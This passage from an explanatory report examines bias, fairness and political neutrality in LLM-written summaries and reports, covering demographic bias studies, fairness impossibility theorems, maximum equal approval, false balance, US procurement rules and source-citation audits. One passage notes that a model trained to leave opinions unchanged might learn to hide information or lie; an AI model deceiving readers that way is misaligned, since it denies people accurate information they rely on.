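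Rickman did not measure whether the summaries affected anyone's care, and an average difference of 5% might change few decisions. But a small average difference can include serious cases. In another pair, Gemma reported a man's fall and a fractured bone in his neck, while the woman's summary mentioned only her current situation and healthcare needs.

Newer models have shown less sign of bias in a related task. Young and Matthews asked 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to assess pain in patients who differed only in race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study showed a significant difference after correction. Pain ratings differed by less than one point on a scale from 0 to 10, which is too little to matter. The results for opioids were less conclusive, because a smaller study of four models could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

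The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The reference patient, a white man, received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. These were treatment decisions, and a model that treats patients equally when making them could still write biased summaries.

### Summaries of life stories

Swapping a few words works for a short care note, but race and gender can shape a person's whole account of their life. Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, therefore left the source text unchanged. They used 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans described their lives as chapters of a book. Three small open models summarised each interview and listed the person's core values, first from the interview alone and then with an added sentence stating the interviewee's race and gender.

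When a sentence added to the request identified the interviewee as a Black man, all three models became less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth among his values. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. The interviews were the same with and without the added sentence, so it must have caused these shifts. But the researchers gave each person only their true description, so they did not test whether a model would be less likely to list personal growth for a white man if the request called him Black, as a full counterfactual test would.

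Three psychology researchers also read eight of the interviews in full and judged the summaries. They found racial stereotypes in 8% to 21% of the summaries of Black interviewees, depending on the model, and in none of the summaries of white interviewees. Gender stereotypes were more common in summaries of men than of women. The models tended to leave out painful events, and one woman's detailed account of childhood sexual abuse was missing altogether.

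Some of the problems were plain errors. One Black interviewee had described growing up with few positive experiences of white people, and a summary unfairly changed this to "hatred for white people". However, eight interviews are too few for precise rates, and the raters agreed only moderately. Subbiah and colleagues describe many of the measured shifts as small and say some of the models may still be good enough to use.

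### When identical treatment is the wrong standard

A person's gender or race should sometimes make a difference to a summary, but the counterfactual test assumes that it never should. Rickman excluded notes that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific matters such as a mastectomy, because changing the pronouns would have changed the situation described. The study therefore cannot show how the models handle the cases where gender matters most.

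A note about a 30-year-old with pain in the lower abdomen might record that nobody has done a pregnancy test. That may be the most important fact in the note if the patient is a woman who could be pregnant, but it is irrelevant if the patient is a man. A summariser that treated the two notes identically would either leave out something vital for the woman or include something pointless for the man. The principle that like cases deserve like treatment does not require identical summaries here, because the cases differ in a way that matters. A better standard than identical treatment would allow summaries to differ only where an attribute such as sex changes what the reader needs to know.

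Applying that standard requires judging what is medically relevant, and people can get this wrong. Young and Matthews cite research in which half of a sample of white medical students and residents held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and white people. Those who held these beliefs also rated a Black patient's pain lower. Anyone who defends a difference in treatment as medically relevant therefore needs evidence for that claim.

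LLMs may not be reliable judges of relevance either. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) assigned a gender to the model itself and asked it how much the patient's gender mattered to a diagnosis. The answer could change with the model's assigned gender, even when the patient's details stayed the same.

### Reports that contain risk scores

Some reports also make predictions about people. A care summary might label a resident as being at high risk of a fall, and a court report might include a score for the risk of reoffending. Several reasonable standards of fairness for such predictions conflict mathematically. The conflict can be stated with four quantities, measured separately for each group:

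- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who go on to have a fall.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who go on to fall.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who fall whom the system did not label high-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not fall whom the system did label high-risk.

Chouldechova shows that they are related by the equation

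FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

To see why, take a group of *N* people, of whom *pN* will fall. The system correctly labels *pN*(1 − FNR) of those who will fall. For every correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong labels by (1 − *p*)*N*, the number of people who do not fall, gives the formula.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people differ only in how common falls are. In both groups, the label is correct 80% of the time it is applied (a PPV of 0.8), and the system misses 20% of falls (an FNR of 0.2).

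| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People who fall | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly labelled high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly labelled high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not fall | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Among people who are not going to fall, those in group A are four times as likely to be mislabelled as those in group B. Better software cannot remove this gap while the PPV and FNR stay at these values. The same conflict arises whenever the base rates differ, the PPV is equal across the groups but below 1, and the system catches the same nonzero share of cases in each group. It disappears if the base rates are equal or if the system never raises a false alarm.

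Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores with any number of levels. Their first condition is calibration, which means that in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30%, for example, should turn out to have the outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that the same should be true of people who do not have it. All three conditions can hold only if the outcome is equally common in both groups or the available information allows perfect prediction. The theorem applies to human judgements as well as software.

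Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk that defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At those rates, a label with the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

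The base rates may be misleading. Chouldechova points out that the data include only offences that came to the authorities' attention, so if the police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, that group's recorded rate will be too high relative to the other's.

These results leave open the possibility of fair scores, because one can choose which criterion matters most. In the example, the system could keep its PPV at 0.8 and reduce group A's false positive rate to 0.05, but it would then miss 80% of that group's falls. Alternatively, both groups could have false positive and false negative rates of 0.20, but the label would then be right for 80% of the people who receive it in group A and only 50% in group B.

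The better choice depends on what the label leads to. Missing someone is the more serious error if the label brings a home visit and help with preventing falls, but a false alarm is a grave injustice if a high-risk label leads to a longer prison sentence. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately recommend no criterion, and their mathematics gives no reason to prefer one.

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, argue against choosing a single criterion and would keep several conflicting measures in use, because each reflects a view of fairness that some people hold. They cite a study of 18 real-world datasets in which many models came close to meeting several criteria at once when the researchers allowed small differences between groups. This is compatible with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, which also covers approximate fairness. As the permitted differences shrink towards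 zero, the groups' base rates must become nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect, but larger differences relax this requirement. How large a difference to tolerate is again a moral question.

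## Neutrality between contested views: what it could mean and whether it is possible

Neutrality, the remaining demand on the council's summary, means not favouring one side of a contested question. The philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished it from fairness in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), although people often treat it as a kind of fairness. For Raz, someone is neutral between the parties to a contest if they help or hinder each to the same degree, which can sometimes be unfair. A council officer who helps the two wheelchair users write their responses, and gives no such help to supporters of the closure, is not neutral, but few people would call the help unfair.

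### Procedure, aim and effect

The philosopher John Rawls asked in *Political Liberalism* (1993) how a state could be neutral between its citizens' "comprehensive doctrines", meaning their overall views about life and right and wrong. He distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect.

A procedure is neutral if people can justify it without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to values such as impartiality, consistency and an equal chance for each party to put its case. For the consultation, a neutral procedure would pass all 100 responses to the LLM, apply the same instructions to each view, and fix these rules before anyone counts the responses. One check is to swap the sides. If 60 people had opposed the closure and 30 had supported it, the procedure should give opponents exactly what it now gives supporters. Proportional and equal representation both pass this check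 but produce very different summaries, so requiring a neutral procedure does not determine what the summary will contain.

Neutrality of aim concerns what the people in charge are trying to do. In the passage of Rawls that Fisher and colleagues quote, a neutral state does nothing intended to help one comprehensive doctrine more than another. An officer breaches neutrality of aim if he wants the road closed and picks the proportional rule because supporters lead by 60 to 30. A colleague with no opinion about the road might have picked the same rule and obtained an identical summary, so nobody can tell from the text alone whether the aim was neutral. It is unclear whether an LLM has aims in this sense, but the developer who trains it, the company that writes the system prompt and the officer who types the request do.

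A summary is neutral in effect if it leaves neither side better placed than it would otherwise have been. Suppose 10 of the 20 councillors favour the closure before reading the summary and 13 favour it afterwards. Compared with having no summary, supporters have gained three votes. But if 14 councillors would have favoured the closure after reading all 100 responses themselves, supporters have lost one vote by that comparison. Whether a summary is neutral in effect therefore depends on the comparison chosen, just as an estimate's statistical bias depends on its target.

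Rawls claimed only neutrality of aim for his theory of justice. The theory is not neutral in procedure, because it rests on substantive moral principles. He thought neutrality of effect was impossible in practice, because the institutions of any just society influence which beliefs gain followers.

Raz wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and this applies to all three kinds. In the consultation, asking the LLM only about residents' "concerns" departs from a neutral procedure, but less than a retrieval limit that drops every opponent. A summary that changes one councillor's mind departs less from neutrality of effect than one that changes five. But there is no obvious way to combine the three into a single score, and a careful procedure with an honest aim can still have a large effect.

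### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues agree with Raz about degrees, but they argue that complete political neutrality is out of reach. Their case has five main premises:

- Every answer on a political topic takes some position. Even the idea of neutrality affirms particular values, such as tolerance and civility.
- The midpoint between left and right is itself a political position.
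- Silence or inaction favours the stronger side.
- Nobody can verify neutrality, because effects are uncertain and intentions are partly hidden.
- LLMs absorb leans from their training data and human raters, and chance can tilt a single answer even if the average is neutral.

The consultation summary does rely on some values, namely that residents' opinions matter and that people who disagree should be described civilly. But these values concern how to conduct the dispute, and supporters and opponents of the closure can both hold them. They may still affect the two sides unequally. If opponents wrote angry letters and supporters wrote polite ones, putting everything into civil language would weaken the opponents' case more. Relying on such values means that a summary cannot be neutral about the value of neutrality, but it does not prove that the summary must favour one side on the closure.

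Recommending the midpoint between contested views does take a side. An LLM that proposes a part-time closure as the sensible compromise has sided with ten residents against the other ninety. The midpoint also depends on which proposals are being considered. If someone suggested closing every road in the town centre, closing just one would start to look moderate. A summary, however, can report what each group wants and why, and attribute each argument to the people who made it, without recommending anything.

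Fisher and colleagues support the claim about silence by citing arguments that inaction can worsen racism in the United States, and that neutrality in international conflicts often benefits the stronger nation. The stronger side is easy to identify in a war between a large country and a small one. It is harder to identify in the consultation, because supporters lead among the responses, opponents lead in the town, and the road stays open, as opponents want, if the council does nothing. If the LLM refused to summarise the responses, that might well help one side, but someone would have to find out which. The claim about silence is a good reason not to assume that refusing is neutral in effect, but it is a weaker objection to a summary that gives the facts and arguments and withholds only a verdict.

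Intentions and effects are hard to verify, but a summary can be neutral even if nobody can prove it. Evidence is also available, even without proof. A system prompt that tells the model to stress the benefits of closure is strong evidence of intention, and researchers can estimate effects by giving different summaries to randomly chosen readers. Procedure, which this premise omits, is easier still to inspect, because the council can check which responses reached the model and what instructions came with them.

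The technical premise describes the present state of LLMs more than a permanent limit, and Fisher and colleagues call the complete removal of bias an unsolved research challenge. A model's general lean need not affect every text it writes; a model that tends to favour higher taxes can still count 60 letters correctly. If chance produces a one-sided draft, an officer can compare it with the responses and reject it before councillors read it. That safeguard is much weaker for a long report on a national controversy, because nobody has a complete set of the arguments to compare it with.

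### Neutral between whom?

The argument refutes the idea of a text that favours no viewpoint at all, but few defenders of neutrality claim that such a text is possible. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, concedes that neutrality towards all cultures and historical eras is probably impossible in practice. He still advocates a strict professional standard, under which a writer lays out every side of a disputed question without stating or implying that one of them is correct, and he accepts that neutrality comes in degrees.

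Neutrality between named parties on a named question is a more modest goal, and none of the five premises rules it out. The council has to be neutral only between three views about one road. Philosophers who debate state neutrality mean something much broader. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* describes defenders of state neutrality as denying that the state may use its power to encourage ways of life it considers valuable.

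However, stating the question also involves a choice. The council asked whether to close the road, but some residents may have wanted it to ask how to make the road safer, which would have allowed options such as a pedestrian crossing or a lower speed limit. The summary can be neutral between answers to the council's question while still accepting the council's choice of question.

Fisher and colleagues consider whether neutrality is worth having. Their reasons in favour include respect for people's freedom to make up their own minds and the difficulty of knowing which view is best. But they point out that people tend to prefer models that share their opinions, and that including every viewpoint may mean including poor information. They conclude that developers should approximate neutrality and propose eight techniques for doing so.

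### Why "no effect on opinions" is a poor definition

Even if complete neutrality is unattainable, a developer still needs to know what to approximate. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, argues that it would be a mistake to choose one obvious candidate, neutrality of effect, under which an AI system should leave people's political opinions unchanged.

Stray discusses an experiment from early 2024 in which people talked about politics with several LLMs. The researchers told the models to include their own "subjective thoughts" but did not ask them to persuade anyone. People across the political spectrum became up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. A developer could remove the effect by repeating the experiment many times and adjusting the model until talking to it no longer changed voting intentions. But this training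 would penalise every change of mind, whatever the reason for it. The model would learn to keep people from changing their minds, and might do so by arguing with them, hiding crucial information or lying.

Suppose one resident's response includes the ambulance service's finding that the detour would add six minutes to emergency journeys. An accurate summary would mention it, and a few councillors might turn against the closure as a result. A summariser trained to leave readers' opinions unchanged would have to omit the finding or offset it with something reassuring. Most people would consider either of these worse than the change of opinion.

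In Stray's view, the shift towards Biden is therefore not evidence of bias by itself, because it matters why people changed their minds. It is legitimate to persuade people with good arguments, but not by manipulating them or omitting important perspectives. This distinction is sensible but hard to use as a test, because someone has to decide which arguments are good and which omissions matter, and the two sides often disagree about both.

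### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposes that a neutral answer to a controversial question is one that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on each side. Stray calls this *maximum equal approval* and presents it as a quantitative version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy. It tests the text's effect on readers, but only whether they accept the text, and their opinions on the issue may change in either direction.

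The two halves of the definition can conflict. In the following example, the council has three drafts of its summary and has asked supporters and opponents whether each draft fairly includes their view. (Advocates of a part-time closure come in below.)

| Draft | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Gap | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 40 | 40% |
| B | 55% | 55% | 0 | 55% |
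| C | 60% | 58% | 2 | 58% |

Strict equality selects draft B, the only one with no gap in approval between the two sides. This is odd, because both sides like draft C better. Comparing each draft's approval on the side that likes it less selects draft C, which at least 58% of each side approve of. Adding the two percentages would select draft A, which most opponents reject.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, resolve the conflict with a definition in two steps. Let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) be the approval that the two sides give to answer *y* to question *x*. The first step removes any answer if another one has more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, *P*(*x*). The second step picks the remaining answer with the smallest gap:

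*y*\* = arg min |*s*₁(*x*, *y*) − *s*₂(*x*, *y*)|, for *y* in *P*(*x*)

Draft C scores higher than draft B with both sides, so the first step removes B. The gap between the two sides' scores is 40 points for draft A and 2 for draft C, so the second step selects C. The highest-minimum rule also selects C.

The two rules can select different drafts. If there were only two drafts, one with approval of 75% on one side and 56% on the other, and the second with 55% and 57%, neither would beat the other on both sides. The smallest gap would select the second draft, and the highest minimum would select the first. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that different measures of balance can give different results when there are few answers to choose from, although the measures they tried gave similar results in their own data.

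### Testing the definition on 20 issues

Stray and colleagues tried out the definition on 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and immigration. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heavily charged, and collected eight answers to each. Five were ordinary answers from five different models. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three, one from each side's perspective and a "balanced" one that gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

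In the main study, 7,434 people in the US each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve). The table shows average ratings for some of the answers and labels the two sides of each issue by their usual political alignment.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues where it was on the Pareto frontier | Issues where it was the maximum equal approval answer |
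|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |
| GPT 5.4, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |

Grok's result shows why equal ratings from the two sides are not enough. Its average ratings were almost identical, but on nearly every issue some other answer pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. By contrast, the one-sided conservative answers were often on the frontier because no other answer pleased conservatives as much, but the other side disliked them.

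On all 20 issues, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, so people who disagree about a policy can often approve of the same text about it. On average, people's approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% lower than their approval of an answer that argued their own side. The drop was much larger on a few issues, reaching 26% among the conservative side on abortion. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people who object to the answer including the other side at all.

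Participants also rated whether each answer was fair, and they rated answers that argued only for their own side barely higher than balanced ones, by 2% at most on average. Asking one group whether a summary is fair is therefore a poor test of neutrality, and comparing ratings between groups is more informative. The participants were all from the US and rated short answers to questions, so the results may not apply to a long report or a summary of documents.

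### Who counts as a side?

Maximum equal approval requires someone to divide people into sides. Stray and colleagues did this separately for each issue, using a standard survey question such as "Should abortion be legal?", because political parties are a poor guide. In their data, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little connection with the main divide between liberals and conservatives. A text balanced between the parties could therefore still be unbalanced between supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

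In the consultation, the council might count only supporters and opponents as sides and overlook the ten people who want a part-time closure. Suppose half of these people approve of draft B, but only 20% approve of draft C, which hardly mentions their idea. If they count as a third side, draft C no longer beats draft B on every side. Draft B becomes the neutral choice without any change to either draft, because it now has the higher minimum approval (50% against 20%) and the smaller spread.

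The ten also become very powerful, since their approval rate counts as much as that of the 60 supporters and each of them can change it by ten percentage points. Stray and colleagues mention the alternative of aiming for approval in proportion to each side's size, which brings back the choice between equal and proportional representation.

A side that is hard to please can also distort the result. Suppose opponents dislike every draft, and the council must choose between one with 70% approval from supporters and 19% from opponents, and one with 20% from each. Neither draft has higher approval on both sides. The council would pick the 20/20 draft whether it chose the smallest gap in approval or the highest minimum, even though that draft has 50 points less approval among supporters and only one point more among opponents. A group that understood the rule could exploit it by withholding approval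 from any draft that treated its rivals well.

### When one side is misinformed

A text can also gain approval by leaving out a relevant fact. Suppose most opponents wrongly believe that the closure plan includes a new parking charge. A draft that corrects them might win approval from 70% of supporters and 35% of opponents, while one that doesn't mention parking charges gets 60% and 58%. Maximum equal approval selects the second draft, and councillors who share the misunderstanding will vote on the basis of it.

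Stray and colleagues chose issues that depend on values for their experiment and left disputes about facts to future studies. For example, they asked whether people favoured carbon taxes rather than whether the climate was changing. They also hypothesise that having to satisfy opposing sides may encourage accuracy, because each side will object to the other's false claims. The hypothesis seems least likely to hold when both sides share a mistake or one side resents the correction.

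A better approach is to require accuracy first and compare approval only among the drafts that pass. The council would then reject the draft that avoids the parking charge, because it leaves a material mistake uncorrected, and look for the wording of the correction that opponents object to least. This works for a parking charge because anyone can read the plan. It helps less when the facts are disputed and the sides trust different sources.

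### False balance and due weight

Critics call it false balance when a text treats two sides equally although the evidence strongly favours one. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004), the best-known study of the problem, examined articles about global warming from four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% of the sampled articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it. By then, climate scientists broadly agreed that humans were contributing. The journalists had followed a professional norm of reporting both sides, so the articles could be neutral in procedure and aim and still mislead readers about the state of the science.

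From 1949, the Fairness Doctrine required US stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting viewpoints. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on neutrality in the media and AI, many people believe the doctrine led broadcasters to avoid controversial subjects. The essay also notes a general risk that neutrality will give fringe views equal airtime.

Wikipedia addresses false balance with its rule of due weight. Editors should give each significant view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, not its popularity among editors or the general public. A view that only a tiny minority holds may get no space at all, except in an article about that view. Under this rule, the newspapers would have given the natural-fluctuation theory much less room.

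Due weight suits the factual parts of the consultation. If 25 opponents write that the detour will take 20 minutes and traffic engineers have measured it at four, the summary should report both the widespread worry and the measurement. Giving the two figures equal standing would be false balance, but omitting the 25 letters would misreport what residents said. The rule helps little with whether a quieter street is worth a four-minute detour, because that is a question of values and no source is an authority on it. Many claims combine facts and values. "The closure will ruin the high street" contains a forecast about shops, which economists could assess, and a view about how much the shops matter.

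The opposing sides can also disagree about which sources are reliable. Fisher and colleagues point out that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints. If it does, and a summariser follows the better sources, the side whose sources it discounts will see it as biased.

People also complain of false balance when their only objection is to the other side's values. One participant in the experiment by Stray and colleagues objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin". Vouchers were included as a dispute about values, so the complaint shows how strongly the participant felt but isn't evidence that the answer misrepresented anything.

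### How US procurement rules define neutrality

The US government has had to turn these ideas into contract terms. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told agencies how to apply the order. Under the first principle, truth-seeking, models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, ideological neutrality, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs.

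The word "intentionally" makes this mainly a rule about neutrality of aim. A developer breaks it by secretly instructing a model to praise a policy, but not if the model leans to one side because of the web pages in its training data, without the developer intending it. The rule exempts judgments "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user", so an agency employee could ask for the best case for closing a road and receive a one-sided text.

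The order itself may not be neutral. It bars models from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) refers to policies that the American left mostly supports and the right mostly opposes. DEI is the only example in that principle, and Vought's memorandum leaves it out when restating the rule.

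An agency cannot observe a developer's intentions, so the memorandum has it collect indirect evidence. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, guidance for users and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency that wants more can ask for system prompts, details of training, and the results of tests that compare a model's answers to paired political questions. Prompts and training details are evidence of what the developer intended and did, and the tests examine the outputs directly. The memorandum also treats neutrality as more important for some products than others, and suggests that truth-seeking will probably be the more relevant principle for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

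The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, had trouble turning the neutrality principle into a standard clause. Its draft of March 2026 repeated the ban on intentionally encoding ideological judgments. The law firm Baker Botts objected that the draft gave no standard for telling "ideological content" from a legitimate safety measure, so the government might treat a company's tests for demographic bias as ideological. After GSA revised the draft in June, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined three other groups in urging the agency to remove the "ill-defined" principles. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a contractors' association as saying that companies supplying models they do not control "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

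GSA dropped most of this language from the clause it issued in the autumn. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure an LLM to answer factual questions and to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The model must also acknowledge uncertainty. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A formal rulemaking process is to follow.

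This version still judges developers by their conduct, but it requires an effort to be accurate and no longer forbids taking sides. Neutrality still matters in testing, because the government keeps the right to run automated assessments for "bias" and "unsolicited ideological content". It may also suspend use of a model at any time, so a contractor could make every reasonable effort and still lose business over a test result. Contractors must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias in a model's outputs.

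The clause does not define neutrality for those tests. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but says "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, welcomes the shorter clause as a sign of how "unworkable" the original requirement was. GSA could not abandon the principles altogether because the executive order still binds it. Contractors must still provide documents about the principles on request.

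Other departments have kept the original wording or principles. The Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting officers in May to build both principles into purchases of LLMs. The Pentagon followed on 20 October with guidance that, as Harper reports, makes compliance mandatory but lets each part of the department adapt the template language to its own purchases and their risks. A company that sells the same model through GSA and to the Pentagon may thus have to promise reasonable efforts towards accuracy in one contract and no intentional ideological judgments in the other. The memorandum behind both expires in December 2027 unless the White House budget office extends it.

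## Selection: how the choice of sources and content shapes a report

Selection is the choice of which sources and facts enter a text and how much space each gets. The LLM makes only part of that choice. Most residents never wrote to the council, so most of the town's opinions are missing before the LLM starts the council's summary. Training, searching and reading each remove more, and the length limit removes most of what is left.

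Small biases at these points multiply. The ratio of supporters to opponents in the town is 40 to 50, or 0.8. Supporters were 2.5 times as likely to respond, so the ratio among the responses is 0.8 × 2.5, or 2. Suppose a search then finds supporters' responses 1.5 times as often as opponents', and the model uses the supporters' responses it reads 1.2 times as often as the opponents' responses it reads. The ratio in the summary is 2 × 1.5 × 1.2, or 3.6. Someone who checks the summary against the documents the model read will detect only the last factor, 1.2.

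### What people never wrote down

If the town has 10,000 adults, then 9,900 did not respond, and the 100 who did were 1.5% of the closure's supporters and 0.6% of its opponents. An LLM that receives only the 100 responses cannot work out these rates. Even if it reports every response correctly, a councillor may conclude that supporters outnumber opponents by two to one, when opponents are actually ahead by five to four.

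Even without a survey, the summary can make this mistake less likely by stating that 100 of 10,000 adults chose to respond. The council could also compare the respondents' ages and addresses with census figures. A councillor who sees only the percentages can't tell how many people responded or how they compare with the population.

In Edinburgh, a market research company stopped people in the street to ask about a trial Low Traffic Neighbourhood, a scheme that included road closures. Of 311 residents, 50% supported it and 24% opposed it, according to The Edinburgh Reporter's *Low Traffic Neighbourhood support based on 'skewed data' campaigners say* (2024). Opponents of the scheme called the sample unreliable. In a consultation on the council's budget, however, the most popular suggestion for saving money, made by 712 respondents, was to stop such schemes and related walking and cycling projects.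 The cycling news site road.cc reports that the council called the response its largest ever to a budget consultation, but not a representative sample. Two reports, each based on only one of these sources, could both quote accurately and leave opposite impressions. Both results may be right, since the survey concerned a single neighbourhood and the consultation was about where to save money.

Who responds also affects which arguments there are to summarise. *DOCKET* (2026) analyses comments on proposed US regulations and finds that companies wrote mainly about costs, law firms about legal authority and trade unions about safety. No group raised every concern, so a summary of comments from companies alone might never mention safety. Governments also influence who responds. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares three countries' requests for public comment on AI and links differences in who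 replied to how each government publicised and designed its consultation.

LLM-written comments are a poor substitute for the missing human ones. In *DOCKET*, 60% of their claims were about procedure, compared with 16% in human comments, and only 0.8% were from personal experience.

Organisations can affect later summaries by what they publish. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study of chatbots' answers about US politics. The models were more likely to reproduce a party's case coherently if campaign material, official records and news coverage all presented it the same way. A party with an equally good case but a scattered written record would seem less convincing.

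### What entered the training data

Gaps in the training data matter more when a model writes a report than when someone gives it all the source material, because for a report it has to select what to search for and what background to supply. If its training data rarely covered part-time road closures, for example, it may never search for evidence about them.

Gaps in training data affect local subjects and small languages most. Icelandic has about 370,000 speakers, so models have little high-quality text to learn from. Finn, Bell and colleagues, in *The 2026 Midterms*, found that AI answers about US elections tend to drift towards the national level. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that chatbots now avoid some of the obvious errors of earlier models but still give voters a less complete picture than state and local sources do. Neither finding shows that training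 is the cause, since a poor search could have the same effect.

Developers could count the documents in a training collection by language, region and publisher, but they rarely publish such figures. Readers also cannot tell which parts of an answer came from training, especially when the answer has no citations. In a 2025 audit, 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's cited no website.

### What a search retrieves

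For that audit, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran 55,936 queries through six AI search systems and through Google and Bing. The AI systems cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while the first page of ordinary results listed an average of 10.3. Of the websites that came up, 37% appeared only in the AI answers. People who switch to AI search therefore see fewer sources and often different ones, though not necessarily worse ones.

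Other audits measure the political leaning of the sources. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations in the answers that 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave to real users' questions. About 9% of the citations were to news outlets. Yang classed an outlet as left- or right-leaning according to whether registered Democrats or Republicans tended to share its links on Twitter. Depending on the company, left-leaning outlets received 14.5% to 26.3% of the news citations and right-leaning ones 0.3% to 1.2%. Most of the rest went to outlets in the centre. Two news agencies, Reuters and the Associated Press, accounted for 35% of the news citations from OpenAI's models.

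Whether this imbalance is a bias depends on the target used to judge it. At least 89% of each company's news citations went to outlets with high quality ratings. If fewer right-leaning outlets have such ratings, a system that selects for quality will cite fewer of them, and the question is then whether the ratings are fair. The LLMs also may not be the main cause of the imbalance. In the audit by Zhang, Ye and colleagues, the sources from all the search engines, including Google and Bing, leaned left on average.

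A study in Iceland found a lean in the opposite direction. Before the August 2026 referendum on resuming European Union membership talks, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the EU, in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*. When the system searched the web, the Icelandic news outlets it cited had audiences to the right of the population. In 287 answers, it never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source.

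But these patterns changed when the researchers put the same questions to the same model a few days later and required it to list its citations in a fixed format. The rightward lean disappeared, and the model cited RÚV 50 times. An audit of one version of a product may therefore be a poor guide to another, even when both use the same model.

Reviewers also judged individual sources, and flagged at least one as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the 187 web-search answers they examined. Most flags rest on one person's judgement, because few answers had more than one reviewer. Listing preferred websites in the model's instructions raised those sites' share of citations only from 12% to 21%. When restricted instead to the service's own archive of vetted articles from 2011 to 2013, the system answered only about half of the questions, compared with more than 90% when it searched the web. Neither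 approach guarantees balance. Einarsson and colleagues point out that an answer can present only one side even if every source passes review, as would happen if a search returned 20 well-argued letters from supporters of the road closure.

### Partisan and state-controlled sources

Politico Magazine reported in September 2026 that chatbots were citing partisan websites about candidates in the US midterm elections. In the study that NOTUS describes, however, chatbots mostly cited news coverage, though the strongest references included explanatory pages from party platforms and campaign websites. A campaign website is a good source for a candidate's promises but a poor one for an opponent's record, so a count of partisan links cannot show how serious the problem is.

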